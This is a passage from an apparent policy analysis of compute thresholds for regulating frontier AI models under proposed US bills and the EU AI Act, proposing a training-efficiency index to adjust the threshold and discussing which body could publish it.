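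The definition of spending includes security and evaluation, so a company just below the limit could stay there by cutting its safety work. The bill adds a developer's figures to those of its affiliates, but defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a subsidiary that the developer controls directly, which is almost certainly unintended.

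*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal. That proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a discussion draft from June with the same compute threshold but no spending test. It would count a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million in the previous year, and as a large one only if its revenue exceeded $500 million. A company without revenue would therefore have no duties as a frontier developer, however powerful its model. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by dropping the revenue condition from its lowest tier.

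The later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is lighter for companies in the middle. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the earlier draft would make every large developer hire a licensed verifier within a year, and every six months after that, to check both compliance and whether the safeguards were adequate. The FRONTIER Act requires this deeper assessment only for very large developers.

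### Should the EU raise its threshold?

France asked the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold before the duties took effect in August 2025, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). By July 2025 Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold, and both governments wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism.

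Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that more than 20 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, so the new threshold would soon have to rise again. It would also exclude all three example models.

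The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation by Parliament and the member states. The reasons Article 51 gives for doing so include algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, according to the copy on ai-act-law.eu. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update as of April 2026.

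The two reasons in Article 51 can support opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware lets more developers afford a given amount of compute, so more models exceed the threshold. That is a reason to raise it if the regulator can examine only a few models.

At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimate, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP set in 2023 would have to fall to 4.4 × 10²³ by 2026 to represent the same capability. To keep covering only the leading models, it would instead have to rise with frontier training compute, which grows four- to fivefold a year, reaching between 6.4 × 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁷ by 2026. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

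The EU is short of evaluators. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026, the unit would have about one person for every two models. With 24 models above 10²⁶, it would have three people for every two. But a shortage of evaluators doesn't make the models that go unevaluated any safer, and the EU could hire more people. Erben and colleagues also give a better reason for raising the threshold, which is that society may adapt. If better defences make a capability less dangerous, fewer models with that capability need close attention.

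A regulator could set one threshold for basic tests, which could fall as algorithms improve, and another for a full assessment by its own staff, which could rise as frontier models advance. When a capability spreads to models that use less compute, Erben and colleagues would rather the Commission use other legal powers than lower the main threshold, because a lower one would bring in many old models. Their approach depends on the Commission finding the new models that matter, and a low threshold for basic tests would help it do so.

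Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them, so lowering them would require Congress. The official would also have to consider algorithmic efficiency, which is normally a reason to lower the compute threshold. At current growth rates, frontier training compute increases 16- to 25-fold in two years. Erben and colleagues propose two reviews a year, with published forecasts of future thresholds so that developers can plan.

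### Where could an index help?

Many countries raise their income-tax brackets in line with a price index, so that inflation alone does not push people into a higher bracket. A regulator could adjust a compute threshold in a similar way, using an index of training efficiency:

threshold now = original threshold / efficiency index

If developers now need half as much compute for the same capability, the index is 2 and the threshold halves. The index could come from a hedonic regression that explains capability *C* by training compute *F* and a term *δ*ₜ for each year:

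*C* = *k* ln *F* + *δ*ₜ

This is Ho and colleagues' equation for forecasting capability, with the time-dummy method from price statistics added. Holding capability constant and solving for compute gives

efficiency index = *e*^((*δ*ₜ − *δ*₀) / *k*)

Suppose that *δ* rises by 0.15 a year, an invented figure. Ho and colleagues' estimates of *k* for Llama models range from 0.12 to 0.20. Depending on *k*, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to between 2.9 × 10²⁴ and 4.7 × 10²⁴ after one year, and to between 2.4 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after three years. The highest three-year value is more than four times the lowest, so adjusting the threshold automatically would be risky. The index could still be useful evidence at each review, and a law could limit how far the threshold moves in one year.

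The regression also assumes that progress is the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict. Ablation studies would be a useful check. They remove one improvement at a time and measure how much worse the model becomes. Erben and colleagues raise the possibility that regulators could fund these studies, but point out that they are prohibitively expensive at the scale of the leading models, so the results would still need extrapolating.

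An index could also supply conversion factors for different designs. Multiplying DeepSeek-V3's compute by slightly more than 3 to account for its mixture-of-experts design would put it above 10²⁵ FLOP, but published factors range from 2 to more than 10. That range is too wide for imposing heavy duties but acceptable for deciding which models to test. A regulator could apply the highest plausible factor and run the basic tests on every model that exceeded the threshold. These would include DeepSeek-V3, and the regulator would then use its test results as evidence instead of the conversion factor.

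### Who could publish it?

In the EU, the obvious candidate is the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It already ran the group of 15 outside experts whose studies include both the compute proposals and the capability index. In the United States, the draft Great American AI Act would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) catalogue ways to measure AI systems and test how well those methods work. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, CAISI's director would also recommend each year, starting by January 2028, whether to update the law's main definitions.

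The body that publishes the index should not also decide which models the law covers. A regulator with too few staff would be tempted to choose a method that reduced its workload, and one that wanted more power could choose a method that covered more models. Statistical offices already handle a similar conflict when they publish the price indices that governments use to adjust pensions and taxes. They also collect confidential figures from companies and publish only the totals, as an index based on closed models would require. They know much less about AI, so they would need help from a technical body such as the Joint Research Centre or CAISI.

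Epoch AI has more experience than any of them with estimating training compute and combining benchmark results. It could provide data and an independent check on the official figures. But it can't compel companies to disclose anything, and a legislature might reasonably object if a private group changed which companies had legal duties by revising its method.
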